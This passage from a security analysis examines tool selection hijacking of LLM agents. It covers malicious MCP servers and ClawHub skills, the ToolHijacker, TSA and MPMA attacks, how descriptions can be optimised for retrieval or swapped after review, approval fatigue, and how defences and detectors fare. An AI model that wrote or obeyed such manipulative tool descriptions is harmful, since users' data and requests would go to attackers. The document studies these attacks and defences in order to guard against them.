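- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand in a historical copy of ClawHub. It counts republished copies separately, and its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

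These are all counts of listings, not of installations or victims, but they do show how easy it is to publish tools. An attacker who publishes many tools gets many chances at the later steps. If 100 tools each had an independent 0.08% chance of being in a user's library, as in the worked example, 7.7% of users would have at least one. The real chances wouldn't be independent, since a registry that catches one tool may remove everything from the same account.

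*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined how 703 malicious skills from ClawHub worked. Of these, 607 (86.3%) offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The text was persuasive, but its purpose was to get malware installed, not to get the skill chosen over similar tools. Two other skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, manipulated the agent directly by redefining its identity and goals, but this didn't involve competition between tools either.

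In another case, from June 2026, an npm package named mcp-server-postgres impersonated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of security problems, records that the package ran its code automatically on installation and sent out details including the computer's name, so the attack did not require an agent to select the tool.

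| Case | How it attracted installations | When the harm began | Did it need to win a choice between tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | The name of a real service | When the agent sent an email | No sign of this in the code |
| ClawHub skills, 2026 | Lookalike names, inflated ratings | Usually when a user or agent installed the fake prerequisite | No |
| mcp-server-postgres, 2026 | The name of an official server | On installation | No |

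He and colleagues cite public reports of another case, in which an MCP server posed as a harmless tool and got an agent to read a connected Gmail account and send out its contents. As they describe it, the server steered the agent's use of a separate service, which is different from tool selection hijacking.

These cases suggest that attackers have had easier options than hijacking tool selection. Someone who can persuade a user to run a program can steal passwords at once, without needing an agent to select a malicious tool. This is a good reason not to treat a 90% ASR as a forecast of actual thefts.

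Tool selection hijacking is still relevant, however. Many MCP servers run on the provider's own computers, so connecting to one doesn't let the provider run code on the user's machine, and the provider depends much more on the agent calling its tools. A business that wants paid calls may also have a strong reason to write a persuasive description and none to distribute malware. The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist, because investigators look for stolen data and suspicious code, and a description that diverts requests looks like ordinary advertising.

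### Changes after approval

A check at installation may not cover what the agent reads later. In the MCP Registry, a publisher can't edit the metadata of a published version and has to submit a new version. But this metadata describes the server as a whole, with its name, location and a short summary. The server provides the tool descriptions when a client connects. Microsoft notes that servers can change their list of tools at any time, although only 226 of the 1,470 in its survey (15%) declared that they might.

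An attacker can use a plain description to get past reviewers and users, then replace it with one tuned to make the model select the tool. People found ToolHijacker's text suspicious, but that would not prevent installation if the text were added afterward. With a local package, the user can prevent the swap by staying on a reviewed version. This is harder with a remote server because its operator can change the descriptions without the user installing anything.

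Removing a malicious tool from a registry doesn't end the exposure. When the MCP Registry deletes a server, it marks the entry as deleted but usually keeps the metadata available, and marketplaces decide whether to drop the listing. Copies on users' machines keep running, as Koi pointed out after the developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm. For users who never hear about the problem, the chance that an installed tool is still present may therefore be close to 100%.

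Because one server can provide many tools, people may also install a malicious tool they never looked for. Someone who wants a calendar tool might choose a server that also includes a malicious weather tool. The agent can then consider that tool for weather requests, even though the user never compared it with others. In such cases, the probability of installation in the exposure chain depends on how attractive the calendar tool is, which the hijacking experiments don't measure.

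### Agents that find tools themselves

Some agents can search a public catalogue while working on a request, so they could add a tool that the user never chose to install. For example, the ClawHub skill mcp-registry lets an agent search the MCP Registry and helps it prepare a configuration for the server it finds. ClawHub's security audit rates the skill safe for searching but warns users to vet any server it helps them set up. One of the tools in TSABench lets an agent install other MCP servers. He et al. warn that it is harder to ensure the source is trustworthy when agents install servers on their own.

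Both examples are add-ons, so someone first has to give the agent this ability. They don't show that popular clients search open catalogues by default. GitHub's MCP server also offers dynamic tool discovery, but it only lets the agent enable more of GitHub's own tools. The MCP Registry's documentation advises applications that run agents to connect to marketplaces or other registries built on its data instead of using it directly.

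When an agent searches for and installs tools itself, a malicious tool still has to be published and survive checks, but a retriever's ranking replaces the steps in which a person finds and installs it. ToolHijacker's test on ToolBench is the experiment closest to this case. If half of all malicious tools survived the checks, as in the worked example, and the ASR were 85%, as it was for GPT-4o in that test, about 43% of relevant requests would go to the attacker, roughly 600 times the 0.072% in the example with a human installer.

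The 43% figure is probably too high for any real marketplace. It is based on the assumptions that search results depend only on the similarity between the request and the description, that the catalogue has few near-copies, and that nobody has to approve the installation. Ranking servers by reputation would make it harder for an unknown publisher to appear among the top results, unless the attacker can fake the reputation, as the ClawHavoc attackers did with their ratings.

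## How do deployed clients choose tools, and what do the test prompts leave out?

Once a malicious tool is in an agent's library, the client determines when the model sees the tool's description and what the model can do next. Most hijacking experiments replace the client with a short script and a fixed prompt, so their attack success rates (ASRs) depend partly on what that prompt allows the model to do.

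### What the test prompts allow

Shi and colleagues require ToolHijacker's target model to output the name of exactly one tool and nothing else, so it can't answer the request itself, ask the user a question, call two tools or explain its choice.

Forcing the model to pick a tool raises the ASR, because requests that it would otherwise have handled alone become extra chances for the attacker. Suppose an unrestricted agent would call no tool for a share u of requests, and the malicious tool wins the same proportion of the rest as it does under forced choice. Then

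$$\text{ASR}_{\text{free}} = (1-u) \times \text{ASR}_{\text{forced}}$$

If u = 10%, the ASR against GPT-4o on MetaTool would fall from 96.43% to about 87%. The value of u could be much larger for some of ToolHijacker's target tasks, such as polishing a résumé or suggesting a Father's Day present, which GPT-4o can do without any tool. The true drop may be smaller than the formula predicts, since a persuasive description could also lead an agent to call a tool it didn't need.

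Limiting the model to one tool makes the test understate the risk from an attacker who wants data. An unrestricted agent might call two weather services to compare them, and a single call to the malicious one exposes the details in the request. The forced-choice ASR misses any case in which the malicious tool would have been the agent's second choice.

It's hard to tell whether the ban on explanations makes attacks more or less successful. Writing out its reasons might help a model detect an odd instruction in a tool description. But in an example from Wang and colleagues, the model's explanation for choosing the malicious tool just repeated the description's claim that it was the best tool in the world.

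The prompt also gives ToolHijacker's attacker an advantage that isn't stated in the threat model. In the formula for the gradient-based attack, the shadow setup has the same opening and closing instructions as the target system. The optimisation then makes one particular output more likely, in the format those instructions require. A real attacker would have to guess how the client words its prompt and how the model must express a tool call, so the gradient-based ASR is probably too high. The gradient-free attack doesn't tune individual tokens, so a change of prompt should affect it less.

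Dai and colleagues test TSA with the official MCP client, which lists the tools in the system prompt. They tell the model to reply directly if it needs no tool, and otherwise to pick only one and fill in the arguments. The option to decline makes the ASR more realistic, but the model has little reason to use it because each TSABench query is supposed to require a tool. They also tell the model to turn the tool's result into a short conversational reply. The prompt has no instructions for checking the result or trying another tool.

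ToolTweak's setup is the closest of the three to how developers usually connect a model to tools. Sneh and colleagues use native function calling, in which software converts each tool's definition into the format the model learned in training, such as XML tags for Qwen or a Python-like list for Llama 3.2. They add no system prompt of their own. An operator's system prompt could change which tool the model chooses, for example by naming a preferred weather service.

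Some models make several tool calls at once, and Sneh and colleagues count only the first. If the malicious tool is called second, the attacker still receives the request but they record a failure, so the selection rate can understate how much data is exposed. If the malicious tool is called first and a competitor's tool second, they record a full success even though the competitor lost no business, so the rate can also overstate how much business is diverted.

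### From loading every tool to searching for one

A client can put every tool definition in the prompt, as the TSA and ToolTweak tests do, but this uses more tokens as the library grows. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, part of its Claude documentation, gives the example of a setup with servers for GitHub, Slack and three other services, where the definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before Claude does any work. Anthropic also reports that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available.

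The alternative is to defer most definitions, keeping them out of the model's context until it searches for them. Claude starts with a search tool and perhaps three to five frequently used tools. When it needs another tool, it writes a search query, the system returns the matching tools with their full definitions, and Claude chooses among them. Anthropic recommends this for libraries of ten or more tools and ordinary loading for smaller ones. Nous Research's *tool search* describes a similar feature in the Hermes Agent client, which also returns five results by default.

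This resembles ToolHijacker's two-step pipeline, though the search works differently.

| | ToolHijacker's test | Claude's tool search |
|---|---|---|
| When the search runs | For every request | When the model needs a tool that isn't loaded |
| What the system searches with | The user's request | A query or pattern written by the model |
| How it finds matches | Similarity of vectors | Keywords or text patterns, though developers can add vector search |
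| Which text it searches | The tool document, of which the attack optimises only the description | Names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions |
| How many tools it returns | 5 | 5 by default, more if the model asks |
| Size of the library | 199 or 9,650 tools | Up to 10,000 deferred tools |

ToolHijacker's setting of k = 5 matches a common default, and even its ToolBench library would just fit within Claude's limit. The main uncertainty is whether text tuned for a dense retriever, which compares vectors, would rank as well in a keyword search.

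One of Claude's two search methods uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. It scores a document d for a query q as

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(c+1)}{f(t,d) + c\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here f(t, d) is how often the word t appears in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average document length. IDF gives more weight to words that few documents contain. The constants c and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75, though Anthropic doesn't state which values it uses.

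BM25 adds nothing to a document's score for a search word the document doesn't contain, so it can't match "forecast" with "weather" as a dense retriever can. It also gives longer documents lower scores. With the usual constants, a document of average length that mentions a search word once scores 1.0 times that word's weight, while a document twice as long scores 0.71 times the weight.

ToolHijacker's gradient-free text would probably do fairly well in such a search. The part written for the retriever describes the tool's function in ordinary words, many of which should match the query. The part written to influence the model's choice adds length but few useful keywords. The penalty for length should be small, though, because Shi and colleagues found that their malicious descriptions were about as long as legitimate ones.

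There is less reason to expect the gradient-based text to work in a keyword search. Its retrieval part starts from the same ordinary description, but the optimisation then replaces tokens to raise the similarity score computed with one embedding model, Contriever. Those replacements give no particular advantage in a keyword search and may remove a word that would have matched. All four retrievers in the ToolHijacker tests compare vectors, so Shi and colleagues' attack hit rates (AHRs) don't apply directly to keyword search.

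Claude's other method uses regular expressions, which are patterns that text either matches or doesn't. Claude tends to write broad ones, such as one that matches any tool mentioning "weather". A malicious weather tool would almost certainly match, but so would every legitimate one. Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify which five results Claude receives when more than five tools match, so there is no way to estimate how likely the malicious tool is to be among them.

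Because the model writes the query, retrieval depends less on how the user phrases the request. If a user asks whether to move a picnic indoors, Claude might search for "weather forecast" even if the user never mentioned the weather. That query would help the malicious tool as much as the legitimate ones, so ToolHijacker's pipeline could underestimate the AHR of a client that works like this on indirect requests.

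Deferred loading also limits when the malicious description can affect the model. If a client loads every definition at the start, the description is in every prompt and could affect the model's behaviour even when the user wants something unrelated. With tool search, Claude doesn't see the description until a search finds the tool, so the description can't influence whether Claude runs that search or what it searches for. After that, the definition stays in the conversation, and Claude can use the tool again in later turns without another search.

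Anthropic advises developers to use keywords in their tool descriptions that match how users describe tasks. ToolHijacker's retrieval text follows the same principle, so an attacker can get much of the same benefit just by following the documentation. A rule against writing for the search engine would also penalise honest developers.

### Built-in tools and named services

Third-party tools don't start on equal terms with the client's own. The blogger oldeucryptoboi, in *How Tool Search Defers Tools to Save Tokens*, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has dozens of built-in tools and defers the definitions of MCP tools. If a built-in tool can do the job, the model may never search, and the malicious tool then has no chance whatever its description. For a client with deferred loading, the chain becomes

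$$P(\text{selected}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

As an illustration, if an agent searched for a tool on 60% of relevant requests, the search returned the malicious tool 95% of the time, and the model then chose it 90% of the time, the overall ASR would be 51%. ToolHijacker's test always runs the retriever, which fixes the search rate at 100%. A convenient built-in tool could reduce a high ASR by making the agent search less often. The reduction would be large for fetching a web page or editing a file, which a coding agent can often do itself, and small for a specialised service such as a paid database.

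Tool names can also affect the search. Anthropic recommends starting each tool's name with the service's name, as in "github_" or "slack_", so that one search finds the whole group. If a user asks for something on GitHub, a query containing "GitHub" will favour those tools and could leave out a malicious tool with a generic name. That tool could still match if its description mentioned GitHub, since the search also covers descriptions. A plain weather request names no service, so the prefix doesn't guide the model's search in this way.

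### Jobs that take several steps

A working agent often chooses several tools in sequence, and each tool's output becomes part of the context for the next choice. Dai and colleagues came closest to testing this by using tasks that need several tools. In their test, TSA had attack success rates of 82.5% on MetaTool and 80.1% on MCP-Atlas, while AMA reached about 43% on both benchmarks and GAPMA stayed below 29%.

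Dai and colleagues don't describe how they scored these tasks, which makes the 80.1% hard to interpret. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a malicious competitor, and the outcomes are independent. If the attack counts as successful when the agent picks a malicious tool at least once, a rate of 33% per step would produce an ASR of 80%. If it must succeed at every step, the rate per step would have to be about 95%. The 80.1% could also be the rate for a single choice, if only one step in each task had a malicious competitor or if each call counted as a separate trial.

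The five models in the study were also less reliable on these tasks without an attack, picking the correct tool for 76 to 82% of MCP-Atlas queries. An ASR of 80.1% is thus about as high as their normal accuracy.

Earlier choices can affect later ones in ways that separate trials don't capture. Suppose a job needs five weather lookups, and an agent choosing afresh picks the malicious tool half the time. If the agent chooses afresh for each lookup, it sends at least one request to the attacker in 97% of such jobs. If it keeps using whichever tool it tried first, it does so in only 50% of jobs, but in those it sends all five. The average ASR per call is 50% in both cases. An agent with a memory of past sessions could keep using the same tool in later jobs.

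Failed calls can also change the result. Suppose the agent chooses the legitimate tool first in 20% of cases, that tool fails in 30% of them, and the agent then turns to the malicious tool. An ASR of 80% on the first choice would rise to 86% by the end of the job. But the malicious tool has to return something useful, or the agent may abandon it. ToolHijacker's test doesn't measure how failed calls or useless output change the agent's choice.

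### Approval prompts

Many clients ask the user for permission before they run a tool. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor or on the command line, shows the server's name and the selected tool's name and description. Dai and colleagues give an example in which a news tool's description contains an open order to the agent to choose that tool. They suggest that a user could plausibly notice this and refuse, but they didn't test whether users do.

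The user has less information than the model had. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the prompt shows the tool the model selected but doesn't compare it with the tools the model didn't select. A user who sees that a weather tool is about to answer a weather question has no obvious reason to object, especially if the tool's description looks innocent, as TSA's does.

Approval affects whether the selected tool runs, but not the ASR. The best figures on how people respond to approval prompts come from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default, Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention. Some developers turned off the prompts with a command-line option.

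Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that users should approve, so both careful and careless users could have approval rates near 100%. The 97% figure therefore doesn't measure how often users would approve malicious calls.

A more informative test planted dangerous commands. Human testers caught them in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), according to the developer site Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If users stopped hijacked tool calls at the same rates, approval would reduce a 90% selection rate to 78% on average, and to 85.5% late in a session.

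Even these block rates may be too high for tool selection hijacking. A knowledgeable user could recognise a dangerous command, but a call to the wrong weather service may look normal. However, ToolHijacker's openly worded descriptions might stand out more than a disguised command if the client displays them.

Human approval is also becoming less common. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In this mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself, and a separate safeguard monitors actions before they run. Auto mode remained optional for enterprise customers and API developers. For many individual users, whether a hijacked call goes through therefore depends mainly on automated checks. Anthropic tested those checks with dangerous commands, so the test doesn't establish how they handle a harmless-looking call to an attacker's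 tool.

### MPMA's tests in Cline

Wang and colleagues ran their MPMA experiments (AAAI 2026) in Cline, so their ASRs come from a real client with its own prompt and tool format. They tested eight servers, which provided weather, time, news headlines, web search, cryptocurrency prices, web page content, conversion of web pages to Markdown, and help with installing other servers.

Each test used one malicious server and five competitors with the same function. The competitors shared a name, and GPT-4o paraphrased their descriptions so the wording wasn't identical. A client choosing at random would therefore pick the malicious server one time in six, or 16.67% of the time.

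The simple attack puts a sentence before the tool's description that calls the tool the best in the world. Its ASR was 100% in almost every setting. Putting "best" in front of the tool's name also usually reached 100%, though it sometimes fell below 16.67% on GPT-4o. The subtler attack, GAPMA, had much more varied results. It uses four advertising styles, which imitate expert advice, appeal to emotion, exaggerate, or suggest benefits indirectly. The table shows the ASR averaged over the eight servers.

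| Model | Expert advice | Emotional | Exaggerated | Indirect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 95.00% | 83.75% | 88.75% | 91.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.25% | 63.75% | 65.00% | 90.00% | 78.75% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.00% | 38.75% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 73.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.00% | 53.75% | 28.75% | 73.75% | 62.81% |
| GPT-4o | 22.50% | 17.50% | 13.75% | 35.00% | 22.19% |

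The imitation of expert advice had an ASR of at least 95% on four of the five models, but on GPT-4o its ASR was barely above the neutral share. Wang and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o has specific defences. That seems doubtful, since the much cruder sentence of praise worked on GPT-4o almost every time.

Wang and colleagues say their study was limited in scale partly because they lacked automation, and running a real client by hand takes time. They used only ten queries per server, most of which changed one word in a single template, such as the city in "What time is it in Tokyo?" Of the 160 combinations of model, style and server, 93 scored exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that the ten queries usually amounted to one choice repeated ten times.

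The neutral share of 16.67% is also a calculated figure rather than a measure of how often each server won before the attack. Wang and colleagues don't describe changing the order of the servers either. If a model always preferred the server in one position, the malicious server could score 0% or 100% for that reason alone. Averaging over eight servers reduces this problem only if the malicious server's position varied.

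The Markdown queries also narrow the client's normal choices by telling the agent to use an MCP server, which discourages it from doing the conversion with its own tools. Cline can ask for approval before a call, but Wang and colleagues don't mention whether a person approved each one or whether they switched the approval prompts off.

A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how strongly the competing tools affect the outcome. They installed eight versions of the time server, six with manipulated descriptions and two with the original. Qwen3 chose the version described as the best in the world, but DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose an original version every time, and their replies gave a preference for the most straightforward tool as the reason. Wang and colleagues call this "over-manipulation" and suggest that the models treated so much promotional text as a reason for caution.

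GPT-4o chose the exaggerated version for every query. In the main experiment, the exaggerated time server had an ASR of 0% on GPT-4o against five ordinary competitors. If the text was the same both times, GPT-4o went from never choosing it to always choosing it because the other descriptions changed. A test with only ordinary competitors can evidently make the ASR too low as well as too high.

Wang and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker could earn. They put the yearly revenue of one popular web search server at $310,250, based on 170,000 installations, 1% of users paying, ten calls per paying user each day and $5 per 1,000 calls. Those inputs give $31,025. Assuming that the attacker's server is already installed alongside its competitors and wins every request, they estimate that it would take about $248,000 a year from the leading search servers. Because of the earlier error,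 that total is far too high even if one accepts the assumptions about installation.

### TSA's simulation in Cline

Dai and colleagues report a 100% ASR from their simulated user in Cline, but this result is hard to judge because they do not report the model, the number of requests, the number of repetitions, or the competing tools.

The number of requests matters a great deal for a perfect score. If every trial succeeds, the lowest true rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

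$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With three trials, the true rate could be as low as 37%. The lower limit rises to 74% with ten trials and 90% with thirty. These limits assume independent trials, but ten versions of the same question are not independent.

The competing tools matter just as much. If the library held no other tool for the task, an honest server would probably have scored 100% too, and the test would show only that Cline can connect to the server and call it. If the library held the legitimate tool that TSA imitated, the result would be much better evidence that the attack still works when moved from a test script to a real client. GAPMA's average rose from 25% to about 74% when Dai and colleagues re-ran it in Cline, so using a real client doesn't by itself make a small test reliable.

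## Do the results hold for current models and real defences?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model as well as the attack, and AI companies replace their models quickly. ToolHijacker was tested on eight models, ranging from Llama 2 7B (2023) to Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024). Its ASRs are therefore results for older models, and claims about current agents need newer tests.

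### Newer models

The most useful newer results come from the TSA study of October 2026. Dai and colleagues tuned the TSA and ToolHijacker descriptions on Llama 3.3 70B, then showed them to four other models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and three from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newest, Qwen3.8 27B, is from a family that appeared in August 2026. Each cell below gives the percentage for TSABench, then MetaTool, with ten tools in the prompt. "Tag" is the attack that only marks the legitimate description as important.

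| Model | Accuracy without attack | Tag | GAPMA | AMA | ToolHijacker | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (used for tuning) | 81.70 / 91.27 | 48.22 / 44.60 | 43.26 / 45.39 | 73.05 / 53.90 | 75.17 / 82.97 | 88.65 / 87.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 90.85 / 84.68 | 30.49 / 33.33 | 44.68 / 41.13 | 77.30 / 59.57 | 42.55 / 58.15 | 90.78 / 74.46 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.61 / 81.27 | 50.35 / 56.73 | 41.13 / 41.13 | 68.79 / 55.32 | 71.63 / 65.95 | 79.43 / 78.01 |
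| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.91 / 92.91 | 29.08 / 61.70 | 24.82 / 34.04 | 73.76 / 51.06 | 71.63 / 62.41 | 75.18 / 75.18 |
| GPT-5 | 91.06 / 93.41 | 42.55 / 76.59 | 36.17 / 51.06 | 67.38 / 63.83 | 80.85 / 88.65 | 92.13 / 90.07 |

GPT-5 picked ToolHijacker's tool for 80.85% of TSABench queries and 88.65% of MetaTool queries. It picked TSA's tool for 92.13% and 90.07%, respectively. With twenty tools in the prompt, the only large change was a seven-point drop for TSA on TSABench. Text tuned on an open model from 2024 therefore also worked on a stronger closed model released later.

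After a rough correction for accuracy without an attack, GPT-5 is about as easy to hijack as the older Llama 3.3 70B. All four of its ASRs are higher than Llama's, but GPT-5 is also better at choosing tools in general, and for ToolHijacker the difference is only eight queries out of 141 on each benchmark. For ToolHijacker on TSABench, dividing each ASR by the model's accuracy without an attack gives 92% for Llama and 89% for GPT-5. For TSA on MetaTool, it gives 96% for both.

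Qwen3.8 was more resistant than GPT-5. It chose correct tools about as reliably without an attack, but TSA's ASR was 15 to 17 points lower on Qwen3.8. Its accuracy was also 9 to 12 points higher than Qwen3 32B's, and TSA's ASR was 3 to 4 points lower. This could be an early sign of better training against manipulation, but two models of different sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

Dai and colleagues suggest that reasoning models such as GPT-5 may be especially sensitive to conspicuous markers, because the tag scored 76.59% on MetaTool. This explanation does not fit the TSABench result, where the tag scored only 42.55%, below both the neutral share of 50% and Qwen3's result.

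GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the main hijacking experiments. Wang tested the effect of praise on newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but used simple sales text instead of an optimised attack. The newest Gemini models tested are from the 2.5 generation. None of these experiments includes the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in autumn 2026, so they don't show how often those models would choose the attacker's tool under ToolHijacker or TSA.

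### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from MCP Security Bench (MSB) that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack. If this holds for tool selection hijacking, we could expect each new generation of models to be more vulnerable. They compared ten models and measured capability as the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 had both the highest completion rate (86.37%) and the highest average ASR (60.94%). Across all ten models, the correlation between the published averages for completion rate and ASR is about 0.81.

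Much of this correlation comes from how MSB defines a successful attack. Most of the attacks succeed only if the agent makes further tool calls, for example to edit a file or stop a program. An agent that is bad at using tools therefore fails at both the user's task and the attacker's. In one attack, the malicious tool requests the name of the language model, which it doesn't need, and the agent has no other tool for the task. Eight of the ten models had identical completion rates and attack success rates in this test, as would be expected if the same call decided both.

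GPT-5 is an exception to the overall pattern. It completed 84.33% of tasks, but its average ASR was 37.17%, below Llama 3.3 70B's 46.61% and GPT-4o-mini's 58.56%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the same model, Qwen3 8B, with reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning raised the ASR from 47.23% to 57.08% and task completion from 51.15% to 64.97%. In relative terms, completion rose slightly more than the ASR.

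MSB tests tool selection only indirectly. In its promotional attacks, the malicious tool is a copy of a legitimate one with an unoptimised sentence of praise added, and an attack counts as successful only if a later harmful step also works. In two versions, the tool's reply contains a planted instruction, disguised either as a message from the user or as an error. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5 0% and 1.25% of the time, respectively. A third version, in which the malicious tool requests the model's name, succeeded 86.25% of the time.

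GPT-5 must have called the praised copy in at least 86.25% of the runs in the third version. The near-zero scores in the other two versions are therefore probably due to its refusal to follow instructions in a tool's reply, and are little evidence of how it responds to praise. GPT-5 followed instructions in tool descriptions more often, in 48.85% of runs, probably because MSB's client puts the descriptions in the system prompt, which models learn to give more weight than a tool's output.

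The last column of the table gives a rough selection rate, which is the ASR for the praised copy divided by the ASR for a tool that asks for the same extra input but has no competitor.

| Model | Average task completion | Average ASR | ASR, no competitor | ASR, praised copy beside the original | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.10% | 19.74% | 46.25% | 11.25% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.49% | 23.37% | 58.75% | 12.50% | 21% |
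| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.98% | 46.61% | 98.75% | 76.25% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.15% | 47.23% | 82.50% | 86.25% | 105% |
| Qwen3 30B | 32.52% | 27.14% | 62.50% | 41.25% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.14% | 30.26% | 36.25% | 26.25% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.37% | 60.94% | 92.50% | 55.00% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.92% | 52.51% | 93.75% | 25.00% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.96% | 58.56% | 95.00% | 5.00% | 5% |
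| GPT-5 | 84.33% | 37.17% | 98.75% | 86.25% | 87% |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were both good at using tools but usually did not choose the praised copy. Across the ten models, the correlation between task completion and the ASR for the praised copy is only about 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few models. The ratios are also imprecise, since each ASR seems to come from about 80 runs, and Qwen3 8B's ratio exceeds 100%. MSB has no version of this attack without the praise, so a preference for one position in the list could explain some of the differences. MSB's results are decent evidence that capable agents complete more attacks, but they give little reason to expect better models to be easier to steer between tools.

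### ToolHijacker against existing defences

Shi and colleagues tested several defences against ToolHijacker and found all of them insufficient. Their ordinary test prompt already contained a simple defence, sandwich prevention, which repeats the task instructions after the untrusted text, so the main ASRs include its effect. They then tried two methods that retrain the model and three that inspect the tool's metadata.

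StruQ separates the model's input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow instructions only from the prompt. SecAlign trains the model on examples of planted instructions, each paired with a safe and an unsafe response, so that it learns to prefer the safe one. The gradient-free attack had an attack success rate of 99.71% on MetaTool and 92.71% on ToolBench against StruQ, and 96.71% and 90.43% against SecAlign. The lowest rate for either attack was 87.43%, for the gradient-based attack against SecAlign on ToolBench.

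These defences train a model to ignore commands hidden in data, but the model must still use tool descriptions as its main evidence of which tool best suits the user's request. It could ignore every command in a description and still select the tool because the description claims it is the most accurate one available.

Known-answer detection also targets a different problem. It prompts a model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the phrase, the detector flags the text as containing a command that took over the model. A description that promotes a weather tool shouldn't interfere with repeating a phrase, and this detector missed every malicious description.

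The other two detectors use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They flag descriptions whose perplexity is above a threshold, which Shi and colleagues set using 100 legitimate descriptions and a target false alarm rate, such as 1%. The windowed version scores short stretches of text separately, so that a few odd words aren't averaged out by an otherwise normal description. The table shows how many of the seven malicious descriptions each detector missed.

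| Detector | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based | False alarms, MetaTool / ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0% / 0.01% |
| Perplexity | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1.01% / 0.85% |
| Windowed perplexity | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0% / 2.99% |

The published miss rate of 85.71% means the detector missed six of seven descriptions. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 42.1% to 99.6%, so the detector might miss fewer than half of such descriptions or nearly all of them. Even seven misses out of seven would be compatible with a true miss rate of 59%. The hundreds of test queries don't narrow the interval, because a detector judges the description and each task has only one description.

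On ToolBench, the windowed detector also wrongly flagged 2.99% of 9,650 legitimate tools, or about 289, while catching two of the seven gradient-based descriptions and none of the gradient-free ones.

Sneh and colleagues provide stronger evidence against perplexity thresholds. ToolTweak's descriptions from DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 were on average more predictable than ToolBench's original ones, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. Their abstract lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce bias, but they report in the results that a simple threshold is ineffective. The malicious descriptions were much longer, though, and length and perplexity together separated most of them from the originals. They suggest training a small classifier on both features but didn't build one.

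A defence is clearly inadequate against an attack if it fails even when the attacker makes no effort to evade it. But most of these defences look for planted commands or unnatural text, and a fluent advertisement needn't contain either, so a defence designed for tool selection could work better than these did.

### Asking a language model to check descriptions

Dai and colleagues tested ToolHijacker's descriptions with five other detectors. MCP-Scanner, MCP-Shield and MCP-Guard combine several methods, including keyword rules and language models, to look for threats such as hidden commands and data theft. GAPMA-D and "LLM Detector" prompt a language model to judge the description. The table gives the share of descriptions each detector flagged, first for TSABench and then for MetaTool.

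| Detector | Tag | ToolHijacker | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scanner | 100% / 100% | 2.12% / 8.51% | 0% / 2.12% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MCP-Guard | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2.12% | 0% / 6.36% |
| GAPMA-D | 4.25% / 0% | 8.51% / 8.51% | 4.25% / 2.12% |
| LLM Detector | 90.1% / 71.7% | 85.3% / 78.7% | 0% / 0% |

LLM Detector flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions on TSABench, about ten times as many as GAPMA-D did. GAPMA-D checks for suspicious intent, while LLM Detector was adapted from a detector for planted instructions, so detection may depend heavily on what the model is asked. If the 85.3% comes from about 47 descriptions, its 95% interval is roughly 72 to 93%.

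If a registry removed every description that LLM Detector flagged, and the remaining descriptions were as persuasive as the removed ones, ToolHijacker's attack success rate on GPT-5 would fall from 80.85% to about 12%. This casts doubt on the original conclusion that ToolHijacker requires an entirely new kind of defence.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate, another detector for planted instructions, but left it out of their results because it flagged every legitimate description. Legitimate descriptions often contain instructions, such as how to phrase an input, so a detector that flags any instruction would exclude many legitimate tools from the registry.

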